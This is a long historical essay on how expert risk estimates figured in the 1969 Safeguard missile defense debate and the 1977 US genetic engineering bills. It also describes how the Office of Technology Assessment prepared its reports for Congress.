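People in the Safeguard debate could have reached different estimates from the same published figures. To justify the system, the administration had to show that Minuteman missiles were in danger. Most Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to destroy a silo, so the forecast depended on a larger one, the SS-9. The Soviet Union had more than 200 SS-9s in 1969. The Pentagon suggested that the Soviets might build 50 a year and have 420 by the mid-1970s, each with three five-megaton warheads that could strike separate targets, for a total of 1,260 warheads. The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969) reported that in May Foster gave a higher projection of 500 missiles and said that possibly fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 US missiles would survive an attack in 1975.

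Most of the intelligence behind these projections was secret, and the White House could decide what to disclose. Nixon's adviser Patrick Buchanan urged him to release information about Soviet and Chinese forces selectively and at well-chosen moments. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, worried that such a campaign would alienate informed people. Nixon announced that SS-9 test warheads had landed in patterns, or "footprints," that roughly matched the layout of Minuteman silos. Time's *Busload of Megatons* called this another disclosure of normally secret material to help get Safeguard through Congress.

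Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist, supplied most of the technical argument for Safeguard from outside the government. He estimated that about 5 percent of a force of 1,000 Minutemen, or 50 missiles, would survive an SS-9 attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens, who had worked on weapons evaluation for the Pentagon and opposed Safeguard, estimated that at least 25 percent, or 250 missiles, would survive.

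The standard calculation starts with one warhead and one silo. Call the distance within which the blast destroys the silo *R*, and the warhead's typical miss distance *C*. Half of all warheads land closer to the target than *C*. The chance that a warhead which works properly destroys the silo is then

*p* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

The distance *R* increases with the explosive yield *Y*, in megatons, and decreases with the hardness of the silo *H*, the blast pressure in pounds per square inch that it can withstand. A common approximation, with *R* in nautical miles, is

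*H* = 14.7 × (*Y*/*R*³) + 12.8 × √(*Y*/*R*³)

If each warhead has a probability *r* of working at all, and warheads fail independently, the chance that a silo survives *n* of them is

*S* = (1 − *r* × *p*)^*n*

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a silo can withstand 300 pounds per square inch, that warheads typically miss by a quarter of a nautical mile and that 80 percent of them work. A five-megaton warhead can destroy such a silo from up to 0.67 nautical miles away, so a warhead that works has a 99 percent chance of destroying it. Because 20 percent of warheads fail, the silo has a 21 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 4 percent chance of surviving two.

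An attacker aiming 1,260 warheads at 1,000 silos can send one warhead to each of 740 silos and two to each of the other 260. About 163 silos, or 16 percent, survive, nearly all because the only warhead aimed at them failed. An attacker who could see which missiles had failed and send replacements would therefore do much better. According to Rathjens, Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could replace all but 15 percent of its failed missiles. Under that assumption, only 4 percent of the silos survive, close to Wohlstetter's figure.

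The table shows variations on these starting assumptions. Every row has 420 missiles, each with three warheads unless the row lists a different warhead count.

| Warheads | Silo hardness (pounds per square inch) | Typical miss (nautical miles) | Are failures replaced? | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five megatons | 300 | 0.25 | 85 percent of them | 4% |
| Five megatons | 300 | 0.25 | No | 16% |
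| Five megatons | 500 | 0.25 | No | 18% |
| One megaton | 300 | 0.25 | No | 29% |
| One megaton | 500 | 0.25 | No | 38% |
| Six of one megaton | 300 | 0.25 | No | 8% |
| Five megatons | 300 | 0.50 | No | 37% |

Both men's estimates fall well inside this range, and both can be reached without arithmetic errors. If the attacker replaces missiles that fail, the number of surviving missiles falls by three quarters. Silo hardness makes little difference against five-megaton warheads, but it matters considerably against the one-megaton warheads that Rathjens assumed. Smaller warheads leave more surviving missiles only if each attacking missile does not carry more of them.

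The best defense of Wohlstetter answers a common criticism, that his result depended on replacing failed missiles, which would have required the Soviet Union to detect failures and assign new targets in the middle of a surprise attack. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey replied to the critics in a letter that *Operations Research* printed among its *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). They pointed out that early in the debate Wohlstetter had also given results for one-megaton warheads with no replacement, using intelligence estimates of how many an SS-9 could carry. Those results were essentially the same, and according to Hoeber and McGarvey the critics never addressed them.

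Rathjens had a reasonable case too. He argued that the gap came from different judgments about what the Soviet Union could do six years later, which neither side could settle by calculation. Garwin, who served on both the Science Advisory Committee and a Pentagon advisory board, agreed with him about replacement. He thought it was possible in principle, but that a Soviet planner would rather have enough warheads to send two to every silo than depend on hundreds of new flight paths computed within seconds. The Pentagon had considered a replacement scheme for its own Minutemen and rejected it.

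Panofsky told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the argument about survival percentages was distracting it from larger uncertainties. The calculations naturally differed because they used different assumptions. Nobody knew how many SS-9s with multiple warheads the Soviet Union would have, and Safeguard would have few interceptors to stop them. The worked example supports him. If the Soviet Union built 300 missiles instead of 420, about 29 percent of the silos would survive whether or not it could replace failures, because it would have no spare warheads.

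### The question the calculations left out

Rathjens conceded to the same committee that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some time in the 1970s. He mainly objected that Safeguard would then add "very, very little" to its survival. Garwin later explained why, comparing the system to a 200-foot rope sold to a climber for a 300-foot descent. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a small Soviet force without a defense, and a large force would overwhelm the defense, especially since the attacker could aim at the radars. Safeguard would be useful only against a force in a narrow range between the two, and the Soviet Union could decide to build past that range.

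Hoeber and McGarvey replied that neither side's forces would stay fixed, and that the United States could expand Safeguard if the threat grew. They also pointed out that critics stressed the limits of existing Soviet weapons when assessing the danger to Minuteman, but assumed that Soviet engineers could use any available technique when assessing Safeguard. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that Safeguard would have worked. By the end of 1969 the Pentagon's internal review had found that about 2,000 arriving warheads would overwhelm a defense at four missile fields, although it expected the system to help against 1,000 to 1,400.

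Other people who knew the equipment were more pessimistic. Early in 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that, according to one Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 Minutemen from an all-out attack. In April he reported that Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, expected Safeguard to meet its technical specifications but to contribute very little to its military missions. Spinardi found these doubts widespread in the government. A test report could therefore truthfully describe the technical progress as very good even though the people who wrote the specifications doubted that meeting them would protect the missiles. The Army's missile defense office had an interest in expressing such doubts, since it was promoting a different design with smaller radars.

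Wohlstetter was right that the danger to US missile silos would grow, but his date was too early, and his calculation could not establish that Safeguard was the remedy. By December 1971 the United States had confirmed no Soviet test of independently targeted warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fear for the silos returned in 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) recalls that some American analysts then assumed the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of US land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own. He notes that US submarines and bombers could still have inflicted enormous damage. Bunn and Tsipis warn that the simplified calculations behind these fears leave out much of what the planner of such an attack could not know.

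### The Operations Research Society judges the critics

Wohlstetter thought his opponents had behaved unprofessionally. In November 1969, three months after the Senate voted, he asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine their conduct. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions. Unlike Wohlstetter, his opponents were not members of the society, and they declined to take part in the inquiry.

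A committee of six spent almost two years on a report, and in September 1971 the society's journal devoted a whole issue to it. The report contained general guidelines for analysts and a 63-page critique of both sides' quantitative analysis. The committee faulted Rathjens, the physicist Steven Weinberg, the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner and others for misleading or careless work, and largely approved of Wohlstetter's.

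Some of the criticisms were sound. Hoeber and McGarvey cite a paper in which Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg charged the cost of all twelve sites to the defense of Minuteman, although most of the sites had other purposes. Rathjens admitted he was wrong to say Wohlstetter had assumed that every failed missile would be replaced. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had studied the debate closely, agreed that Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But he added that Rathjens had publicly retreated two months before the Senate vote, which the committee did not mention. He considered much of the critique trivial, including a long passage about whether Rathjens had misread a Pentagon chart, an error that would not have changed Rathjens's estimate.

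The vote to publish was 8 to 5, and two of the eight had helped draft the report. The five dissenting council members objected that the society should not act as a "quasi-judicial" body that judged how individuals did their work. They complained that the committee had no clear rules and no power to require evidence, and that independent reviewers should have examined the text. One committee member, Howard Berger, also had a conflict of interest. He had been a Pentagon official during the debate, and Rathjens had once removed him from a position at another institution.

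The most important objection was that the committee examined in detail whether Minuteman was vulnerable but said little about whether Safeguard would protect it. Near the end of its report, the committee acknowledged that the administration itself appeared to have avoided the basic issue of how easily an opponent could counter the defense. Garwin pointed out that this discussion took up less than two of the 63 pages. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, answered that the committee had to limit its work somehow and could not have assessed testimony on all US defense systems. That explains the inquiry's narrow scope, but newspaper readers could still mistake a judgment of the critics' conduct for a judgment of Safeguard.

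Philip Morse, the society's first president, complained in the *Boston Globe* that the report gave the impression that people with access to secret information must be right about their assumptions, and that anyone who disagreed was dishonest or unscientific. The White House was pleased with the report. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to Nixon, wrote to congratulate Robert Machol of the society and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" about what they told congressional committees.

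Both sides could have been more careful, but the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) had investigated outside critics and not the officials who had misdescribed confidential advice. Garwin noted that its report ignored the false claim that Foster had discussed Safeguard with the Science Advisory Committee before Nixon's decision. The society's guidelines outlasted the dispute, and GAO reprinted them in a report to Congress on computer war games. In *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol still considered the 1969 debate beneficial because it was the first to explore the technical arguments fully in public.

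### The vote and the shutdown

When Nixon announced Safeguard, one of his advisers expected it to lose in the Senate by 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied senators personally, and the Armed Services Committee approved the money in June by 10 votes to 7. On August 6 the full Senate voted on an amendment that would have stopped spending on Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defenses. The vote tied at 50 to 50, which defeated the amendment under Senate rules, and Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it as well. A second amendment, which would have stopped deployment but allowed research on Safeguard, failed by 49 to 51.

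It is hard to tell how much the calculations influenced the result. Baucom thinks that many opponents had come to see the system as a symbol of military waste and the Vietnam War. Supporters argued that Nixon needed it for the coming arms talks with Moscow, a reason that did not depend on its working especially well. Senator Winston Prouty of Vermont, who surprised his colleagues by supporting it, imagined a president with an extra "button" that could halt an attack without immense loss of life. Safeguard might have done that against a few missiles, but Nixon had said that no system could do it against a full Soviet attack. Prouty, voting in a nearly evenly divided Senate, was therefore still thinking partly of protecting people from a small attack, which the administration had made a secondary purpose.

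In the arms talks, the administration offered at different times to give up missile defenses entirely, to defend only Washington, or to keep the silo sites. The Antiballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The United States kept its site in North Dakota, which became fully operational around the end of September 1975. On October 2 the House voted to shut it down, after Pentagon witnesses confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. The Senate agreed in November, and the Army took the system out of service in February 1976. Spinardi puts the cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

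The treaty strongly influenced this decision, since a single site could no longer grow into the larger system that supporters had hoped for. Congress might have kept an expanded Safeguard longer. But critics had publicly forecast that Safeguard would make little difference to a large attack, and the Army and its contractor had privately forecast the same. Only the critics' version had reached the Senate before it voted. Missile defense remained a research program until President Reagan proposed the far more ambitious Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983.

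## How falling risk estimates overtook the genetic engineering bills of 1977

In the Safeguard debate, senators learned what confidential advisers thought only by calling them as witnesses, but the biologists who invented genetic engineering published their own fears in 1974, before their work had harmed anyone. Members of Congress took the warning seriously and spent most of 1977 trying to pass a law in response. By that autumn, some of the scientists who had given the warning thought it was exaggerated and were working to stop the bills.

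### What scientists feared in 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that this became much easier once biologists found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky ends", which allow any two fragments with matching ends to join. For example, a researcher can attach a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. Bacteria that take up the plasmid copy the frog gene every time they divide, so the researcher soon has enough of it to study.

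Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Biologists generally believed that after decades in culture it could no longer live outside the laboratory. But its relatives live in everyone's intestines, and few of the early gene splicers had studied microbiology or knew how to avoid infecting themselves.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) traces the worry about recombinant DNA to a plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. One of his students wanted to see whether the virus's genes would multiply in *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumor virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut,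 and Berg later dropped the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. They did not say how likely such organisms were, because nobody knew. According to Peterson, scientists were by then discussing eleven possible hazards. One was that researchers might unknowingly transfer a harmful gene in "shotgun" experiments, in which they cut up an organism's entire DNA and inserted unidentified pieces into bacteria.

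About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) recounts that James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, complained that they could not even measure the risks. The scientists still ranked experiments in four tiers, from frog genes in bacteria up to cancer genes in human viruses, and recommended stricter laboratory precautions for each tier. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, issued detailed guidelines based on the same principle. The guidelines banned some experiments and any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. For the remaining experiments, they set levels of physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and of biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria.

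Anyone who broke the guidelines could lose federal research money, but companies received none. The rules were also based on opinion. The Federation of American Scientists (1976) noted that equally informed molecular biologists still disagreed about how to proceed. Time's *Doomsday* reported critics' complaints that David Hogness, who led the subcommittee drafting the guidelines, was himself inserting fruit fly genes into bacteria.

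In testimony for the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, said scientists could not accurately describe how likely the "conjectured hazards" were or what form they would take. Predictions of certain disaster were therefore as misleading as assurances that nothing could go wrong. She made an exception for some experiments with toxins and antibiotic resistance, where scientists already knew that the genes could be dangerous.

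### What the bills would have required

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held the first hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975. He was mainly interested in who should decide whether the work went ahead. Soon afterwards he praised the scientists for stopping their work, but thought it inadequate that they alone had decided both to stop and to start again.

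The question became local in 1976, when Harvard University planned a high-containment laboratory in Cambridge. The city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a social worker. The board heard at least 75 hours of testimony before recommending that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. Other towns began considering their own rules, and many researchers came to prefer a single national law.

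The executive branch also wanted a new law on genetic engineering. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, chaired a committee of federal agencies that examined four existing laws, including one on the control of communicable disease. He reported its findings at a March 1977 hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977). The committee had concluded that no existing law clearly covered all the research, and that companies or universities would probably challenge in court any attempt to stretch one to cover it.

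Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, S. 1217, on April 1. Latker sent universities the bill's text and Kennedy's speech in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. Under the bill, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) would license every laboratory that used recombinant DNA, register its projects and send inspectors. The drafters justified these controls by citing a "possible risk" that the modified organisms might cause disease or alter the environment, but they did not estimate that risk. Kennedy acknowledged that the benefits and dangers were uncertain. Other members were less careful. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York called the research "potentially devastating" in a resolution, and proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the rules.

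Kennedy's committee rewrote S. 1217 over the summer so that an independent commission, instead of the Secretary, would set safety standards and license laboratories. The committee did not want HEW to regulate the research because NIH, which was part of HEW, funded much of it. The commission would have eleven members, at least six of whom could not be biologists. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the committee expected the commission to need about 50 inspectors. Violators could lose their licenses or be fined up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

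Representative Paul Rogers of Florida introduced the main House bill, the *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977), on June 20. It kept authority in HEW, relied heavily on local biohazard committees, and treated research designs as confidential business information. States and cities could set stricter rules only if necessary to protect health or the environment. Scientific societies much preferred this bill to Kennedy's, although it too provided for federal inspection. By 1978 members had introduced sixteen bills in all.

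### The evidence that lowered the estimates

On the day Rogers introduced his bill, about 50 specialists, many of them in infectious disease, began a two-day NIH-sponsored meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They reviewed experiments on whether K-12 could become dangerous. Volunteers who swallowed the strain excreted it within days, and it did not settle in their intestines. Samuel Formal, an Army bacteriologist, had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from *Shigella*, the bacterium behind one form of dysentery. This was stronger evidence than anything available at Asilomar, because researchers had deliberately tried to produce the harm that others feared might happen by accident.

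The meeting's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson in July that the participants unanimously agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen through the insertion of foreign DNA. Because an epidemic requires a germ that spreads from person to person, this statement did not rule out that the bacterium could make one laboratory worker ill, or that it could pass a recombinant plasmid to hardier bacteria in the gut. Some participants later protested that they had reached no consensus on plasmid transfer and considered it a serious concern.

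Researchers had also bred a weakened version of K-12, called χ1776, that was supposed to die outside the laboratory, partly because bile salts in the intestine would kill it. Attempts to establish it in germ-free rats and mice failed, even though those animals have no gut bacteria to compete with it. But Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson found in *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776* (1978) that the strain's sensitivity to bile salts varied. Critics later cited work by Stuart Levy in which weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted. These findings showed that the safety margins were less certain than the guidelines assumed, though not that the bacteria were harmful.

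Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had helped develop the technique and had signed the 1974 letter, made a different argument. He and Shing Chang found that living *E. coli* cells containing the cutting enzyme could cut and join DNA from different sources, without a researcher doing it in a test tube. Cohen told Fredrickson in September 1977 that recombinant molecules were selected examples of a natural process. If so, people had always lived with such combinations, and the 1974 letter had been wrong to treat them as new.

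The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Chang and Cohen had prepared the cells to take up foreign DNA and then picked out the few in which the pieces had joined. They showed that such combinations can form in a living cell, but not how often they form in soil or in an intestine, or whether the particular combinations that researchers wanted to make have ever formed in nature. Natural processes can also be harmful, as the spread of antibiotic resistance among bacteria shows.

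The most direct test of the original fear came too late for the 1977 debate. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH inserted the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors, into K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Polyoma infects mice so easily that even a weak effect should have been detectable. They reported early in 1979 that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid had infected no mice. Some other preparations of the cloned DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. Most biologists found this reassuring because they compared the danger with that of ordinary polyoma. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, who compared it with no danger, argued in *Nature* that the results were cause for concern because they showed that cloned DNA could carry an infection at all.

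The guidelines held back research into the actual risks, because they required the strictest containment for experiments with tumor viruses and few laboratories had it. Fredrickson wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

### How the bills died

The scientific societies had begun lobbying before most of this evidence was available. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University who had just been president of the American Society for Microbiology, brought together leaders of more than two dozen groups. They agreed on principles for legislation and met with Kennedy. They wanted HEW in charge, flexible standards and a strong role for researchers on the local committees. Halvorson told Fields that in four years of experience, foreign DNA had either left the bacteria's ability to cause disease unchanged or reduced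 it. He also complained that the Senate bill gave too much authority "to lay people". New evidence about K-12 could not have settled that objection, which was about control rather than risk.

Latker, HEW's patent lawyer, warned universities in his letter that the bill did not protect research plans they submitted to the government, even plans that involved no federal money. Stanford and the University of California had already applied for a patent on the basic technique. University administrators lobbied hard for a federal law that would override local ones, while environmental groups lobbied against it. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found deep concern that Congress would let states and cities impose harsher limits or ban the work outright.

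Several scientists who had supported the 1974 moratorium now said publicly that they had changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, the Alabama microbiologist who had developed χ1776, came to consider experiments with K-12 harmless. Curtiss (1977) also criticized how the bills defined recombinant DNA. A loose definition could have brought ordinary genetics under the law. Berg decided to write a public letter against the legislation. On September 13 Berg (1977) sent a colleague four drafts, three of them with the same opening and different endings. In one ending he proposed extending existing health law to all laboratories, and in another he proposed that a panel of laypeople, scientists and officials review the evidence and recommend what to do. He preferred the fourth draft, which was shorter, and his second choice was the version about existing law.

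Senators learned of Gorbach's letter and Cohen's results within weeks, mostly through Fredrickson and the scientists who opposed the bills. A university lobbyist had told Fields in the summer that he hoped the Senate would not take up S. 1217 before its August recess, "so it can fester awhile". The delay had the effect he wanted. In September Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois urged his colleagues to wait, and a few days later Kennedy withdrew his support for his own committee's bill, citing Cohen's findings. Chang and Cohen's paper did not appear in a journal until November, and the full Falmouth papers did not appear until May 1978, so Kennedy was relying on summaries from people who already had a position on the legislation.

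The committees also hindered one another's work. Representative Ray Thornton's science subcommittee heard witnesses on twelve days in 1977, while Rogers's subcommittee wrote the main House bill. In November Stevenson's Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space held three days of hearings, which it published as *Regulation of recombinant DNA research* (1978).

Burke Zimmerman, an aide to Rogers's subcommittee, thought the delays had little to do with risk. He wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, early in 1978, that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists had always agreed that the NIH guidelines were sound and should apply to everyone. He thought members had overloaded the bills with amendments about minor procedures, and scientists had objected because they did not understand administrative law. Zimmerman was defending legislation he had worked on,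 and his explanation is too generous to the bills. A commission with a majority of non-biologists would have changed who controlled research, and the scientists who opposed it understood that.

Zimmerman was promoting a simpler bill from Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full Commerce Committee. It would have applied the containment rules in the NIH guidelines to every laboratory, public or private, for two years, with fines of $5,000 for violations. The Secretary could exempt experiments that posed no significant risk, and a commission would study longer-term questions. Fredrickson called the bill the most promising solution so far. Zimmerman expected the clause on state and local rules to be the most disputed. Bills were still before both houses in June 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, but by then Kennedy and several other senators had asked HEW to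 act under existing law instead. The session ended without a vote in either chamber.

In January 1979, NIH greatly reduced the containment requirements for work with K-12, according to a note to Fredrickson in *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. It had also added members from outside science to its advisory committee at the Secretary's urging, which gave the public some of the influence Kennedy had wanted.

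### Good judgment or good lobbying

Congress may seem to have been right to wait, because the estimates of risk fell while the bills were in committee, and a law written in the spring of 1977 would have fixed the rules at their strictest. Even NIH, which needed no vote to change its guidelines, was slow to relax them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on its advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main problem from 1976 to 1978 was the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines. But he estimated that all the caution, from Asilomar onward, had delayed research by two or three years at most.

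But Congress as a body did not decide to wait. Kennedy changed his mind partly because of the evidence, but the House bill failed for other reasons, and its sponsors still wanted a law after hearing about Falmouth. Waiting also had little downside only because NIH's guidelines already covered most laboratories. The guidelines did not apply to industry, where Congress left safety to voluntary compliance. The interim bill of 1978 would have closed that gap and let the rules loosen as evidence came in, so members had a better option than passing the 1977 bills or doing nothing.

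The historian Susan Wright offers a less flattering explanation in *Molecular Politics*, which compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. She argues that scientific uncertainty remained large throughout, so the evidence cannot by itself explain why governments dropped their controls. She points to the interests of leading scientists and the new biotechnology industry. In her view, Asilomar set the pattern by treating the issue as a technical one for biomedical researchers to manage. The organizers did describe their purpose that way, writing in their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), that they had met to review scientific progress and deal with "potential biohazards".

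Sheldon Krimsky, another historian of the controversy, sat on the Cambridge review board. In comments printed with Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), he wrote that scientists who called the research free of risk often relied on analogy and evolutionary theory, or made sweeping claims from little data. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson in February 1977, made one such argument, that natural selection would stop most novel organisms from surviving. That is plausible as a general rule, but it gives no estimate for a particular organism. Krimsky also pointed out that the NIH guidelines dealt mainly with short-term dangers, whereas some diseases take years to appear. The Cambridge board had asked for a national registry of laboratory workers so that researchers could look for delayed effects.

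Wright and Krimsky were not detached either. Wright had raised the first public objections at the University of Michigan in 1976, and Park and Thacher were writing for Science for the People, a radical group that wanted popular control of research. Interests can explain why people push for a conclusion, but they do not make it false. Nor do the scientists' interests fully explain their views. Berg and his colleagues had warned about their own work when they had good reason to keep quiet, and the specialists at Falmouth mostly studied infectious disease and did not need gene splicing for their careers.

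The British comparison does not settle the matter. Britain's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and its policy differed from the American one from 1976 to 1978, but Britain then relaxed its rules too. Wright attributes this to worry about international competition, but one would also expect it if the evidence had persuaded people with quite different interests.

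Her argument is strongest on how scientists reported and used the evidence. Gorbach reported what the Falmouth participants agreed on, and their disagreement about plasmids moving to other bacteria got much less attention. Scientists then cited a finding about one weakened strain, K-12, as a reason to oppose laws covering every organism. John Foster had done something similar with the O'Neill panel in the Safeguard debate, although the biologists' claim about K-12 was far better supported than his claims. A neutral summary of what Falmouth had and had not settled would have helped Kennedy in September 1977. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment for such work by then, but the office did not publish its report on applied genetics until 1981.

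### The record after fifty years

The 1977 forecast about K-12 has held up well. Laboratories and drug companies have used the strain on an enormous scale, and no one has traced an epidemic to recombinant K-12. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, told Distillations before Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 that scientists "simply didn't know" what would keep recombinant DNA from causing danger. Walters agrees that recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique dangers but that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for saying so, and he thinks caution was prudent even in hindsight.

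The good safety record does not show how much the precautions helped. During the years of greatest uncertainty, researchers worked under containment, and NIH banned the experiments that worried people most. Researchers later worked under far looser rules and still had no disasters with the E. coli strain K-12, which suggests that the strain was safe all along. Few people did the banned experiments, so there is little evidence about whether those were safe.

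Lawmakers also can't infer much about other organisms from the record of K-12. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, had made it kill mice that were normally resistant, including some they had vaccinated. They had been trying to make mice infertile to control pests. The result was close to the accident that biologists had feared in 1974, but it occurred in a virus that was already dangerous. A law that exempted K-12 and kept controls on work with known pathogens would have fitted both K-12's record and the mousepox result.

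Some people in 1977 worried more about the genetic engineering of humans than about escaping germs. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned on television that year that recombinant DNA would lead to it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization. NIH punished him by restricting his research grants, a penalty that would have had little effect on a company that funded its own research.

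## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked and what its reports changed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, three years after the Senate's vote on Safeguard. Its supporters wanted technical advice that a president could not withhold or edit. For most of the next two decades, OTA gave Congress careful studies that both parties trusted, but it is much harder to show that they changed what Congress did.

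### What the 1972 law required

Representative Daddario, who had held hearings on scientific advice since 1963, wanted the new office to warn Congress early about the harmful side effects of technology, especially pollution, as well as answer questions. According to Kunkle, critics in industry called this idea "technology arrestment", and the economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that no committee could trace all the effects of a technology, even past ones. Ruff thought Congress should charge polluters a fee instead.

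The bill's sponsors then put more emphasis on independence from the executive branch. In the House debate of February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for his frugality, asked why GAO could not hire the few people needed. Mosher had argued earlier in the debate that GAO examined programs after the fact, while the new office would look ahead.

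Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that the bill let the president appoint four of the eleven members of the governing board. He counted seven votes for the executive, adding the heads of GAO and CRS, whom he also distrusted, and the director, whom he expected the board's majority to choose for being friendly to the executive. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with members of Congress and passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats favored it by 180 to 39, and Republicans opposed it by 79 to 76. House and Senate negotiators then settled on a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, so neither party had a majority. The board appointed OTA's director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

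By law, OTA's basic task was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Congressional Research Service lists other duties, including comparing ways to reach a goal and identifying where more research was needed. OTA had to give its findings to the committees concerned, and it could publish them unless secrecy laws or the board prevented it. Congress did not tell OTA to attach dates or probabilities to its findings, so each team decided how precisely to state a forecast.

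### From a request to a report

A committee chair usually started an assessment, personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports a Senate aide's claim that OTA staff were continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies.

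Staff next checked that OTA had the resources and that interest in the topic was broad and bipartisan. The director sent a proposal to the board, which considered, among other things, whether the technology's effects might be irreversible. According to Warner, the board met for less than an hour on average and usually approved proposals by acclamation, because members' aides had already settled any disagreements with OTA's staff.

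OTA then chose an advisory panel, typically 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to criticize the plan and the drafts. *The Assessment Process* explains that OTA sought a wide range of views and did not try to bring the panel to a consensus. In the drilling example, the two engineers who expected the casing to fail would have sat beside the seven who did not, probably with a power company and someone from a town worried about earthquakes, and nobody would have asked them to agree on a single date. OTA's staff wrote the report and took responsibility for its conclusions, so no panel member could veto a finding.

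A small team did the analysis, with help from contractors. In its early years OTA expected contractors to do most of the work, but their reports were too technical for congressional staff, so OTA's own employees took over the writing, according to Peter Blair, a former OTA manager interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders could review a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to send the final version to the director and then the board with a memo listing the main criticisms and its answers. The board normally took about two weeks to approve a report's release. Shorter background papers did not need its approval.

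Warner estimated in 1984 that a typical assessment ran 200 to 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000. Five OTA employees later examined 18 reports for the office's internal review, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). The reports averaged 254 pages and took an average of 26 months, slightly longer than the two-year term of a Congress. Eleven cost between $300,000 and $600,000. The fastest, a study of exploring the Moon and Mars, took about six months under an experienced director who already knew the subject.

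OTA's reports were supposed to set out options without recommending one. Blair says OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, decided this was a mistake and never did so again. But the internal review, whose advisory panel included Blair, found open or implied recommendations in seven of the 18 reports, and the reviewers thought the evidence justified them in only three. The 1972 law did not forbid recommendations, although many employees believed it did, and the reviewers found no written policy on the matter.

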